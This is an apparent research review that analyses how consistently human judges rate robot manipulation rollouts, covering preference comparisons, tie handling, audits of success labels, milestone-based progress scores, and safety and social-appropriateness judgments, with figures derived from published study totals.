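In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match their own progress scores. Either the scores were equal and the evaluator still preferred one policy, or the preferred policy had the lower score. In one session, both policies moved a mouse as asked and got the same score. The evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try, because the other seemed to drop the mouse too early and had to pick it up again.

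The 11% compares two answers that one person gave about the same pair of rollouts, so it doesn't measure disagreement between people. If every evaluator's preference had matched their progress scores, the figure would be 0%, but two evaluators could still have disagreed about half the pairs. The 11% shows that progress scores leave out some of what evaluators care about. The rate is probably higher among close rollouts, because the 11% also includes pairs in which one policy got much further than the other, and in those the preference and the scores will nearly always match.

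The written explanations suggest where evaluators might disagree. Their reasons for preferring a rollout include swift movement, a lack of corrections, and putting an object down in a more natural place. Using a different criterion can easily change the winner. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated videos of hands, asked people about visual quality and overall performance separately. Among pairs with a clear choice on both questions, the winners differed 38.7% of the time.

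Atreya and colleagues checked their ranking against a reference built from 4,284 rollouts, in which evaluators scored all seven policies on every task. With around 100 comparisons, their ranking came close to the reference. This is good evidence that choices are an efficient way to rank policies. But we learn little about execution quality from this check, because the reference consists of average progress scores, and the two mouse rollouts get the same progress score.

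The researchers also extended the Bradley-Terry model to account for task difficulty, since a task that both policies fail is no evidence of which is stronger. Their version treats a win as one policy solving the task while the other fails. The extension improved the ranking, but its definition of a win is awkward when a judge prefers one of two successful rollouts.

RoboArena stores the videos, so new judges could choose between the same pairs, though from recordings rather than in person. *Event2Reward* (2026) audited what happened in 8,146 of these recordings, with one human annotation for each, but collected no new preferences.

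Bigger collections can also leave agreement unmeasured. For *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,000 blind comparisons from ten volunteers, who judged how well robots imitated a person in a video. Each comparison had only one judge. The researchers argue that this keeps the judgments independent, but two people can judge the same pair independently if neither sees the other's answer.

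Zhou and colleagues rely on repetition instead, and state that different evaluators judged each rollout three to five times in different pairings. The published totals for simulation don't seem to allow this, because 15,000 comparisons of two rollouts each can't cover all 36,000 rollouts even once. They plan to add several judges per comparison and an agreement statistic.

### R2S-Eval: three judges on the same pairs

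In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did show the same pairs of videos to three annotators. Two hundred pairs came from LIBERO, and another 200 came from a simulator that the researchers had matched to seven real tabletop tasks. The annotators didn't know which policies they were watching and had to pick a winner every time.

All three judges made the same choice on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the pairs from the matched simulator, well above the 25% expected if they chose at random. With 200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the difference between the two settings is too small to be meaningful.

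Unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two. When the vote is 2–1, one of the three possible pairs of annotators still agrees. Average agreement between two annotators was therefore

0.785 + 0.215 / 3 = 0.86

for LIBERO and 0.87 for the matched simulator. Chance agreement is 50%, so these correspond to kappas of about 0.71 and 0.73. These are calculations from the published totals, as are the rest of the figures in this part.

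In each setting, 67 of the 200 pairs were easy cases that put a success against a failure. Another 67 had two failures, and 66 had two successes. If the annotators were unanimous on every success-failure pair, then for LIBERO they were also unanimous on 157 − 67 = 90 of the 133 same-outcome pairs, or 68%. The matched simulator gives 70%. These percentages are minimums, because each split vote on a success-failure pair would mean one more unanimous vote on a same-outcome pair.

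The annotators may well have disagreed on a few pairs of rollouts. Their instructions listed smoothness, continuity, completion and control of force, and required them to count jerky or hesitant motion against a robot. The instructions included no guidance on how to weigh a smooth failure against a clumsy success.

At those minimums, two annotators would agree on 78% and 80% of same-outcome pairs. The scores collected by Genua and colleagues imply that two raters would order a random pair of successes the same way about 70% of the time. The comparison is unfair to scores, because half of Wang and colleagues' same-outcome pairs are pairs of failures, and some of those are probably easy to judge. For example, one robot might reach into the box and fumble with the block while the other twitches in place.

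The totals don't show how often the annotators agreed on pairs of successes. If they were unanimous on every pair that included a failure, they were unanimous on only 35% of the success pairs in LIBERO and 39% in the matched simulator, not far above the 25% expected from coin flips. The true figures are very likely higher, since these assume no disagreement on any pair with a failure. Wang and colleagues could settle the matter by reporting unanimity separately for each type of pair.

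### Ties and guesses

A judge who sees no difference between two rollouts but must choose one will guess, and guesses look the same as opinions in the data. Suppose the three annotators agreed perfectly on 71% of the LIBERO pairs and flipped coins on the other 29%. They would agree unanimously on a quarter of the coin-flip pairs by chance, bringing the total to about the published 78.5%. Three people with firm and conflicting views could produce the same number. Guessing between equivalent rollouts does little harm because it hardly matters which one wins, but a real conflict over what good execution looks like matters a lot.

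Researchers also often use forced choice to collect preferences for training. In *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from preferences, ten people made 500 forced choices for each of two simulated tasks. Forcing a choice means every comparison yields a usable label, even when the judge had no preference.

Letting judges declare a tie would help to distinguish indifference from disagreement. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) suggests roughly how often they would use the option. Ten participants compared clips of successful executions on a real robot, using a slider from −100 to 100 on which 0 meant no preference. One method of producing the motions won 69.68% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those that weren't ties, so about 13% must have been ties.

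If Wang and colleagues' annotators had been indifferent that often, guessed when indifferent and otherwise agreed perfectly, they would have split on between 10% of the pairs (if they were all indifferent about the same ones) and 20% (if each was indifferent about different ones). The real shares were 21.5% and 20%, so guessing could explain anywhere from about half of the split votes to practically all of them. The comparison is loose because the videos were different and a slider setting of 3 counts as a preference. The slider study averaged at least two judges per pair of clips, so its data could show how often people agreed, but it reports only the overall preferences.

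Tie rates vary widely with the question. In *HandWorldBench*, 45% of answers (1,259 of 2,792) about whether the motion stayed coherent over time were ties. The test also sensibly includes a "Cannot judge" button, so judges who can't see the contact between hand and object don't have to call the two videos equally good.

How often judges declare a tie also varies from person to person. In the image study, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so 25.7% of the time. A tie option therefore brings back a version of the leniency problem, because people differ in how small a difference must be before they call it a tie. Annotators who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suspect that too many ties hide real differences in quality. It's also possible that those annotators were less attentive, or more honest about close calls.

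One response is to make ties harder to declare. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) instructs its automated judge to call a tie only when both videos show the same level of task completion, to keep uninformative ties from dominating its labels. Human judges could follow the same rule, but they would need another instruction for comparing two complete successes, because the rule permits a tie no matter how sloppy one of them was.

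Researchers also have to decide what to do with ties. Zhou and colleagues give each side half a point. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records ties but leaves them out of the ranking. Suppose policy A wins 15 of 100 comparisons, policy B wins 5, and 80 are ties. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the time and leads by 1.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With half points, A wins 55% and leads by 0.20. A ranks first either way, but only the half-point version reflects that judges usually couldn't tell the policies apart.

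RobotArena ∞ is the largest of these efforts to use paid members of the public. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 8,749 comparisons of six policies, watching simulated videos side by side without knowing which policy was which. They had to describe in writing what each robot did before choosing. To qualify, a worker had to get at least 8 of 10 practice pairs right. Someone guessing at random would do that about 5% of the time, so the quiz should keep out most people who aren't paying attention. But the researchers picked practice pairs with obvious differences, so passing the quiz doesn't show that workers agree on close ones.

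Jangir and colleagues report neither a tie rate nor how often two workers agreed. They give confidence intervals for the ranking, but those would shrink with more data even if people disagreed badly. If the 8,749 comparisons were spread evenly, there would be about 580 for each pair of policies. With no ties and 55% of the choices favoring one policy, the result would be about 2.4 standard errors from an even split, so the ranking would look fairly secure even though 45% of the choices went the other way.

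Some of the comparisons left after removing ties may still be hard. *WorldMark* (2026), another test of AI-generated video, compares people's choices with automatic measurements on ten aspects of the videos. The more ties an aspect had, the less the measurements tended to agree with the choices people did make (a correlation of −0.76). This suggests that the remaining choices are harder to predict where ties are common, though it doesn't measure agreement between people.

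### How model judges compare with human ones

Wang and colleagues collected their human choices to test eight open vision-language judges from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 families. Each model describes both videos, then picks a winner based on the descriptions. The researchers counted how often the models matched the majority of the three annotators.

| | LIBERO | Matched simulator |
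|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agree | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Two annotators agree (calculated) | 86% | 87% |
| Model matches the human majority | 82.9% | 91.9% |
| Model matches one annotator (calculated) | 76% to 87% | 84% to 90% |

The 91.9% is probably a misprint, because the eight individual figures average 90.9%. The calculated range below it uses the lower number.

The models' 91.9% agreement with the majority doesn't show that they predict people's judgments better than people do, even though individual annotators agreed with each other only 87% of the time. A majority is easier to match than an individual because the vote discards dissenting judgments. Individual annotators matched the majority about 93% of the time in both settings, but that figure is inflated because their own votes helped form the majority.

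The fairest way to compare the models with people is by how often each would agree with one annotator picked at random. The published totals give only a range for the models, because the exact rate depends on whether their mismatches fell on unanimous pairs or split ones. On LIBERO, the models probably did somewhat worse than another person would have. In the matched simulator, they did about as well.

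When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the videos in the matched-simulator pairs, the models chose the same video 91.5% of the time. On close pairs, they tended to choose whichever came first. The researchers don't report a repeat test for the annotators, so some of the split votes may come from people who would have changed their minds on a second viewing.

Qwen3-VL-32B did surprisingly well, matching the majority on 87% of the LIBERO pairs and 92% of the matched-simulator pairs. When Genua and colleagues asked the same model to score successful rollouts from 1 to 5, its scores had almost no correlation with the human panel's. A judge that could only recognize success, and guessed when both rollouts had the same outcome, would match the majority on about 67% of pairs. Even if the model was right about every pair that included a failure, it must have matched the majority on at least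 61% of the pairs of successful rollouts in LIBERO and 76% in the matched simulator.

Forcing the model to choose may be part of the reason, because it then can't give every success the same score, as it did with Genua and colleagues' 14 can placements. The two rollouts in each pair may also have differed more in quality. Having the model both score and compare the same successful rollouts would show which explanation is right.

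## Audits of success labels and progress scores

Several of the calculations so far depend on the assumption that people rarely disagree about whether a robot completed its task. A few research groups have audited success labels by having a second person or a measuring program check verdicts already recorded. Error rates vary a lot from task to task.

Disputes about completion have three main causes. The first is an unclear goal. If the instruction is "put the cup on the tray", people can disagree about whether a cup lying on its side counts, and a clearer instruction would settle this. The second is a borderline final state, such as a cup standing upright with a third of its base over the tray's edge, which can be settled by setting a measured tolerance. The third is a hidden result. The gripper may block the camera's view of the cup, in which case another camera is needed.

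### Rechecking people's labels

The best evidence on ordinary success labels comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study that compared policies on tasks such as slicing an apple and setting a breakfast tray. Evaluators who didn't know which policy was running recorded whether each rollout succeeded and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the robot grasped the apple or dropped it. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world rollouts and disagreed with 2.31% of the success labels and 6.25% of the yes-or-no answers.

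That is about 17 disputed success labels in roughly 730 rollouts, which is very good agreement. Kappa would be about 0.95 if half the rollouts succeeded and 0.87 if only a tenth did. These figures would overstate agreement if the checkers could see the original labels, since accepting a label is easier than coming up with one.

Each policy had 50 rollouts per task, so a typical set would contain about one disputed label. An error of that size can't reverse a result of 40 successes against 20, though it could reverse 26 against 25, a gap too small to support a conclusion anyway.

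People disputed the rubric answers nearly three times as often as the success labels. One likely reason is that the final state stays visible, while a grasp may last half a second.

Barreiros and colleagues also used a check that needs no second rater. They worked out from the rubric answers whether each rollout should count as a success, compared this with the recorded label, and corrected five rollouts. This catches slips, such as ticking "success" after answering that the apple never reached its destination, but it can't catch cases where the evaluator misread the whole rollout.

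### Successes that depend on the definition of the goal

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a blocked camera can't cause errors in its success labels. Even so, when Valle and colleagues had annotators review rollouts that a simulator had marked as successes, the annotators decided that some shouldn't count.

| Task | Simulator successes | Rejected by annotators | Share rejected |
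|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 384 | 0 | 0% |
| Move one object near another | 235 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Put one object in another | 155 | 32 | 20.6% |
| Put one object on another | 213 | 45 | 21.1% |
| All tasks | 987 | 79 | 8.0% |

The totals come from the published counts for each policy. The 79 rejected rollouts are separate from the 908 that the engineers rated for quality. One row of the published table shows this by listing nine successes and ten rejections for the same policy and task.

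One example of a rejected success is an object that was already at its destination when the simulator set up the scene. The final state was correct, but the robot hadn't achieved it. This counts as a success if "put the apple in the basket" describes where the apple should end up, but not if it describes what the robot should do. An evaluation must use the second meaning, because otherwise a robot could score points without doing anything.

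Faulty scenes would explain why the annotators rejected similar numbers of successes from each policy. All three policies attempted the same 500 scenes per task, and the annotators rejected 10, 11 and 11 of their successes at putting one object in another, and 13, 17 and 15 at putting one object on another. These unearned successes make up a larger share of a weak policy's total. When the task was to put one object on another, OpenVLA fell from 19 successes to 6, while π0 fell from 110 to 93.

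The 0% for picking up an object depends on a lenient definition of success. The simulator counts a pick-up as soon as the robot has lifted the right object two centimeters for five consecutive frames, even if the robot then drops it. Under the annotators' written criteria, dropping the object and not picking it up again is a low-quality success. Somebody who thinks "pick up the can" means ending with the can in the gripper would call that a failure. The engineers labeled 117 of the 384 pick-ups low quality, and any that ended with the object back on the table would fail under this stricter definition.

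The time limit is also part of the goal, though instructions seldom mention it. Barreiros and colleagues were surprised that their policies turned a mug right side up more often in the real world than in simulation. The simulator stopped every rollout after a fixed time, but the human operators stopped one only if the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, or made no progress for a while. When the researchers cut the real rollouts off at the simulator's time limit, the success rate was similarly low. The robots were often just slow, and whether a slow success counts depends on the time limit.

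Valle and colleagues' annotators reviewed only the rollouts that the simulator marked as successes, so the audit could not find rollouts wrongly marked as failures. The simulator marked about 5,000 of the 6,000 rollouts as failures. A strict rule can fail a rollout that most people would pass. For example, the simulator required an object to be entirely inside its container, so an apple sticking out of a shallow bowl might not have counted.

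### Borderline final states

The 13 demonstrations that passed visual inspection but failed Genua and colleagues' position check are borderline cases. The researchers' conclusion that visual judgment overlooks imprecision is probably right for a can well outside the limit.

This judgment is less clearly right for a can that is barely outside the limit, because the estimated positions can be off by a few millimeters. Elsewhere in their scoring method, the researchers chose a minimum tolerance of 3 mm partly to allow for errors of this size. Knowing how far each of the 13 objects was from the limit would help separate sloppy placements from measurement errors.

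The result also can't show how often people reject a placement that the position check would accept, because people had passed all 360 demonstrations.

A third label for imperfect successes lets raters mark borderline cases, but they may not use it much. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of seven policies on twelve tasks, an operator beside the robot labeled each rollout as successful, suboptimal or failed. "Suboptimal" meant that the robot achieved the goal with a poor-quality finish. Operators chose it for 89 of 2,518 policy rollouts, or 3.5% of all rollouts and 11% of those that reached the goal.

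Later annotations suggest that many more of the successes were flawed. For *Event2Reward*, annotators reviewed 706 successful rollouts from the same project and found that the robot had stalled, or had lost progress and regained it, in 178 (25%). The two sets of recordings aren't identical, and an operator asked about the finish could reasonably ignore a stall halfway through. Even so, the low share of "suboptimal" labels is weak evidence that the other successes were free of such flaws.

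### What the RoboArena audit measured

*Event2Reward* also includes the largest of these audits, which covers 8,146 recordings from RoboArena. Its headline figure is 87.56% agreement, but this is not agreement between two people, and most of it is not about success.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first classified how the rollout in each recording went. One of ten human annotators then did the same without seeing the model's answer. A success could be normal, include a stall, or include a loss of progress from which the robot recovered. In a failure, the robot could either get no further or lose progress and never regain it. The researchers kept the success and failure outcomes that came with the recordings, so agreement on these categories is weak evidence of how often people would disagree over the outcome itself.

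About 90% of the recordings ended up classed as failures, so the choice was usually between the two kinds of failure. A robot that grips a cup briefly and then lets it slip has lost progress, while one that reaches for the cup and misses has not, because it never had hold of it. On a blurry recording, these can look much the same.

The model and the human chose different categories for 1,013 recordings. The researchers sent these to a third reviewer, along with recordings in which the two annotations placed an event at least a tenth of the rollout apart or left something unresolved, for a total of 1,370. The reviewer annotated each recording independently, then compared the result with both earlier annotations.

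| Third party's conclusion | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The human annotation was right | 1,079 | 79% |
| The model's annotation was right | 230 | 17% |
| Both needed revision | 47 | 3% |
| Still unresolved | 14 | 1% |

When the human and the model differed, the human was right far more often, but not always. Sometimes they agreed and were both wrong. Independent auditors inspected 800 of the 6,776 recordings without a detected conflict and found that 26 (3.25%) needed revision. At that rate, about 220 of the 6,776 would need it.

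The reviewers overruled or revised 277 human annotations among the disputed recordings, which is 3.4% of the whole set. If all of the estimated 220 errors among the agreed recordings were also human errors, the figure would be roughly 6.1%. This is close to the 6.25% that Barreiros and colleagues found for rubric questions, which also ask about events during a rollout.

The estimate may be too low for recordings in general. The researchers started with 10,783 RoboArena recordings and kept only those with usable video and enough evidence for at least one judgment about progress or a normal success. That filter makes sense for training data, but it probably removed many recordings in which the camera didn't show what happened. The third reviewer had no extra camera view, so a cup that the gripper hid from the first two annotators stayed hidden.

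### Why progress percentages need agreed milestones

Two people can also agree on everything a robot did and still give it different progress scores. Suppose the task is to open a drawer, put a spoon inside and close the drawer. Robot A opens the drawer, lifts the spoon and drops it on the floor. Robot B opens and closes the drawer without touching the spoon. One lab gives equal credit for each of the three steps, while another divides the task into six milestones.

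| Milestone | Used by | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle grasped | Second lab | Yes | Yes |
| Drawer opened | Both labs | Yes | Yes |
| Spoon touched | Second lab | Yes | No |
| Spoon lifted | Second lab | Yes | No |
| Spoon in drawer | Both labs | No | No |
| Drawer closed | Both labs | No | Yes |
| **Score with three milestones** | First lab | 33% | 67% |
| **Score with six milestones** | Second lab | 67% | 50% |

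Robot B wins at the first lab and robot A wins at the second, even though nobody disputes the facts. It seems odd to reward robot B for closing an empty drawer, so the first lab might decide to count milestones only in order. Robot B would then drop to 33% and tie with robot A. The labs would also have to decide whether robot A keeps its credit for lifting a spoon that is now on the floor.

Barreiros and colleagues also calculate task completion by dividing the number of milestones reached by the total. One of their simulated tasks is to turn a large container upside down. Its six milestones are touching the container with each hand, rotating it past 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and finishing the flip. A robot that only touches the container with both hands gets 33%. In another task, the robot has to put one container on a plate and a smaller one inside it, and lifting the larger container earns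 25%. The same percentage can therefore mean different things in different tasks, and an average over several tasks mixes them.

The researchers acknowledge that the task designer's intended strategy heavily influenced the milestones. If a robot flipped the container with one hand, it would miss a milestone and score 83% even though it finished the task.

Milestones are still useful when success is rare. In a comparison of two policies on five long real-world tasks, the policy with broader training had a statistically clear advantage in success rate on two tasks and in progress score on four. Evaluators scored both policies on the same milestones without knowing which was which, so leniency can't explain the difference. A rubric could still favor a policy whose strategy happens to match its milestones.

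Small disagreements also add up when a rubric has many questions. If people dispute 6.25% of answers and the disputes are independent, about 32% of rollouts with six milestones would have at least one disputed answer. Each disputed answer would move the score by 17 percentage points. The real share of affected rollouts is probably lower, because disputes are likely to cluster in a few confusing rollouts.

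When something goes wrong in a rollout, such as the robot dropping a cup, annotators in *Event2Reward* mark the moments before and after it instead of giving progress percentages. The training method requires only that progress be lower after the drop than before it. People should find it much easier to agree on this than on whether progress fell by 20% or 40%. But the comparison works only within a single rollout, so it can't show which of two robots did a task better.

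### How evaluations settle disputes

One way to deal with disagreement is to have only one scorer per task. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), three people scored the real-world trials without knowing which policy was running, and one person scored all the trials of any given task. The stated aim was to eliminate variability between scorers, and this does keep a strict scorer from penalizing one policy more than another on the same task. But like RoboArena's use of single judges, it doesn't measure whether scorers agree. These three may also agree more than other people would, because they wrote the rubric together.

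*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three evaluators for every real-world trial. Each watches the video independently, without knowing which policy produced it, and scores both the final result and the steps completed. The trial's score is the average of the three. For leaderboard entries, the researchers publish the videos and the evaluators' scores, and users can appeal scores they think are wrong.

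Averaging scores works reasonably well for small differences in judgment, but badly when evaluators disagree about a fact. If two evaluators give a trial 100 and the third gives it 40 because a lid looks open, the average is 80, a score none of them thought the robot deserved. Since the lid was either open or closed, it would be better to look at the video again.

Chen and colleagues filter out "samples with large scoring discrepancies" before averaging. They may drop the whole trial, which would remove some of the hardest cases from the evaluation. Or they may drop only the outlying score, which would raise the average in the example from 80 to 100 even if the dissenter was the only one to notice the lid.

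Appeals can correct mistakes that all three evaluators made. But they will probably correct more scores that are too low than too high, because a team has little reason to report a mistake in its favor. Publishing the videos helps, since rival teams can look for scores that are too high.

The researchers also repeated the entire real-world evaluation three times for three policies. The leaderboard totals look stable, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points in overall success rate, but mistakes in both directions can cancel out over 180 trials per policy. On the task of storing an object in a safe, π0.5's success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points. Because the robots made new attempts each time, the repeats can't show how much of that variation came from the robot and how much from the evaluators. Readers could estimate the evaluators' share from the published individual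 scores, because all three evaluators scored the same videos.

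## Judgments of safety: contact, hazard and felt safety

People who disagree about whether a robot was safe may mean different things by "safe", so looking again may not settle the matter as it could if they disagreed about whether a lid was open.

Suppose a robot arm carries a kitchen knife across a dinner table, nudges a wine glass on the way and offers the knife to a guest handle first. One viewer calls this unsafe because the robot touched the glass, and another because the blade passed close to somebody's arm. A third thinks a robot shouldn't carry knives over people who are eating, however well it does it. The guest who took the knife may have felt alarmed or relaxed.

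| Question | What would settle it | What a disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Did an unwanted contact occur? | Force sensors, object positions, a better camera angle | Somebody missed it, or nobody defined "unwanted" |
| Could the action cause harm? | Injury records, physical tests, facts about who was nearby | Partly error, partly different tolerance for risk |
| Was it appropriate in the setting? | The views of the people who live or work there | Mostly a real difference in norms or taste |
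| Did the person nearby feel safe? | That person's own report | A real difference between people |

The collision items in quality scores like those of Liu and colleagues address only whether the robot made contact. Whether a guest felt safe is an unusual question because two guests can give opposite answers without either being wrong, but an onlooker who guesses how a guest felt can be wrong.

### Whether an unwanted contact occurred

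*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 97 simulated tasks in which the most direct way to reach the goal is unsafe. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot simply grabs the can, the bottle falls, but the simulator still records a success. A separate program uses the objects' positions, contacts and speeds to check whether the robot broke the task's safety rule.

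To check this program, human reviewers watched videos of 240 rollouts and labeled each one safe or unsafe without seeing the program's verdict. The program had a precision of 95.81%, meaning that reviewers agreed with that share of its "unsafe" verdicts. Its recall was 98.77%, the share of the reviewers' "unsafe" rollouts that it also flagged. Only one set of whole numbers fits the published percentages:

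| Type of hazard | Both say unsafe | Only the program says unsafe | Only the reviewers say unsafe | Both say safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 73 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| During the movement | 54 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| Left at the end | 33 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| All rollouts | 160 | 7 | 2 | 71 |

The program and the reviewers therefore disagreed on nine rollouts, which gives a kappa of 0.91. The result is less impressive for hazards present at the start, because the reviewers called 73 of those 80 rollouts unsafe. A program that labeled all 80 unsafe would have had a precision of 91% and a recall of 100%. The program tested flagged two of the seven rollouts that the reviewers considered safe.

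In seven of the nine disagreements, the program flagged a violation and the reviewers didn't. This fits the researchers' warning that brief contacts and small clearances are hard to see in a video. The program counts a contact if it exceeds 0.1 newtons, about the weight of two sheets of paper, and lasts for several frames. Reviewers could easily miss such a light contact, or notice it and decide it didn't matter. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but watching those seven videos frame by frame would show which explanation is right.

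Luo and colleagues don't report how many people reviewed each video or how often the reviewers agreed with each other. We can't infer this from how often the human labels matched the program's. If each video had one reviewer, there was no second opinion to compare, and if several people voted, the final label doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. If two people had each labeled all 240 videos and each differed from the program on nine, they could have differed from each other on at most 18, so they would have agreed at least 92.5% of the time. But the paper doesn't describe such a design.

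The reviewers could also see the task's safety requirement, so they were judging whether the robot met a stated condition, such as moving the bottle before the can. Without that condition, some people wouldn't mind a plastic bottle falling over.

Some of the conditions don't involve contact. If the robot carries a dumbbell over a pair of glasses, the program can record a violation even if nothing falls. The researchers made a judgment about what could have happened when they decided how much clearance the glasses needed.

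### Whether an action could cause harm

A near miss leaves no damage to inspect, so judges have to imagine what might have gone wrong. The most useful figures on how much they agree come from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-generated scenes in which a robot receives a request and has to choose a response. It can proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In scenes that unfold over several images, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a human.

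Three experts who hadn't worked on the original labels chose the best response for 320 examples without seeing the reference answer. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences. The sample contained equal numbers of each response, so chance agreement was probably about 25% for single images and 17% for sequences. On that assumption, two experts picked the same response about 88% and 84% of the time.

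That is good agreement, and some of the remaining differences aren't about danger. If a robot is about to pour a drink next to an electrical socket, two experts may both see the hazard, but one may want the robot to ask where to put the glass and the other may want it to move the glass first. The experts could also mark every response they found acceptable, and they marked more than one for 10% of the single images and 11.7% of the sequences. This was most common when the reference answer was to ask a question (18% and 20%) and rare when it was to refuse (2% and 5%). Having to name one best response makes some of these cases look like disputes, as forced choice does when two rollouts are equally good.

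On the other hand, the scenes may be easier to judge than real ones. The researchers designed each scene around a particular hazard and response, then rejected images in which the important objects weren't visible. In an ordinary kitchen, a toaster might hide the socket. The judges were also experts, so the study can't show whether a robot's owner would make the same judgments.

The same paper reports a kappa of 0.98 between two people who graded AI models' answers against a written reference. All the answers they graded already had the right type of response. The 0.98 shows that the two could apply a marking scheme consistently. It doesn't measure agreement about hazards, for which a kappa that high would be very surprising.

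Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) base the scenarios in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* on US emergency department records, which is sensible because somebody was really injured in a similar situation. In one case, a three-year-old had put a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Five raters per scenario say which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action would change the risk. Asking these questions separately helps because two people can agree that the child might swallow the pill and still disagree about how bad that would be.

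The researchers treat the raters' consensus as the correct answer when they test AI models. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, also includes five-to-ten-second videos in which raters mark the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. The researchers kept only videos for which the raters' times had a standard deviation below one second. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human average in 56% of these videos.

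A person might not do much better than 56%, although that sounds mediocre. If the raters' times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second, only about 38% of them fall within half a second of the average. The spread was presumably smaller in many of the videos, so the human figure should be higher than 38%. The 56% is hard to interpret without the individual times, which would show how much higher the human figure is.

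Exact measurements don't always show which of two actions is riskier. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, describes two ways to score how much room a car leaves around other vehicles. One uses the largest shortfall from the required distance, and the other adds up all the shortfalls.

Suppose a car must stay 1.5 meters from a parked van. Car A is half a meter away for one measurement, and car B is one meter away for five. Car B has the smaller maximum shortfall (0.5 meters against 1.0), but car A has the smaller total shortfall across measurements (1.0 meters against 2.5). Two people who saw the same thing may therefore disagree about which car drove more safely, because one judges by the maximum and the other by the total.

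### Whether an action suits the setting

Many questions that researchers treat as safety questions are partly about manners. For the first version of ASIMOV, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) ask whether an instruction is "undesirable". Cutting a leg off a table with a chainsaw might be desirable for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

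The researchers acknowledge that people differ in what they find desirable, and they choose the benchmark's preferred labels by vote. The best AI system matched those labels 84.3% of the time. To tell whether that is poor or about as good as a person, one would need to know how often a single voter matches the result of the vote.

Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, collected about 15 opinions on each of their simulated living-room scenes through a crowdsourcing website. Participants rated how appropriate it was for the robot to vacuum, carry food, start a conversation and so on, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). On average, they rated vacuuming as less appropriate when somebody was close to the robot, and starting a conversation as more appropriate.

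The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for one set of eight actions and 0.851 for another as evidence that the ratings are reliable. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, or how far a set of items rises and falls together, and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. The items here are probably the eight actions. If so, a high value means that people who approve of vacuuming also tend to approve of mopping.

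Cronbach's alpha can be high even when raters disagree. If one rater gives every action a 5 and another gives every action a 1, alpha is 1, its maximum. Differences in leniency raise alpha, whereas they lower ICC(2,1).

The researchers may instead have treated the 15 raters as the items. Each alpha would then be the reliability of the panel's average rating, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the two reliabilities for a single rater would be 0.34 and 0.28. On either reading, the published figures don't show that individuals agree about what a robot should do in a living room.

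A later version of the dataset, MannersDB+, has 1,000 scenes for each of three robots. *GRACE* (2024) reports 9,238 annotators, while *StARS* (2026) reports 444. The larger number may count completed ratings instead of people, which would mean about three ratings per scene.

*Mind the Context* (2026) averages all the ratings of an image into a single "ground-truth" score for each action, which hides disagreement. An action that everybody rates 3 gets the same score as one that half the raters give a 1 and the other half a 5. A robot trained on the average would treat both as mildly acceptable, although half the people strongly object to the second. *StARS* avoids this by using data that record who gave each rating and trying to predict each person's judgment. Researchers could use the same records to calculate how far people agree on scenes that several of them rated.

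*RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the still images with more than 2,000 short videos. Four annotators per video judged whether each of several possible robot actions would be appropriate. The researchers kept only actions with strong consensus, so the final labels can't show how often people disagree.

Che and colleagues also selected the annotators for agreement. Candidates took a test on 20 samples, and the researchers dropped anybody whose agreement with the others was below the group average. This removes careful people with unusual views as well as careless people. The eight who remained were all Chinese students familiar with this kind of robot, judging videos of Chinese people, so the labels describe what one fairly uniform group finds proper. The researchers chose this design to limit cultural bias, and they plan to study other cultures later.

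Even so, the annotators didn't fully agree on the actions that remained. In the human baseline for the real videos, a person's answer matched an individual annotator's 83.1% of the time. If people used both labels about equally often, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the experts who judged hazards. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a lower figure would be expected if appropriateness depends more on taste than hazard does.

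### Which of two maneuvers is better

Driving involves both safety and courtesy, and traffic laws provide some shared rules. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) prepared 92 traffic scenarios for *The Reasonable Crowd*, with several ways of driving through each, and had multiple annotators choose between two ways at a time. Chang and colleagues check their driving rules against a public dataset of such preferences, but a match between the rules and people's preferences doesn't show how often people agree with each other.

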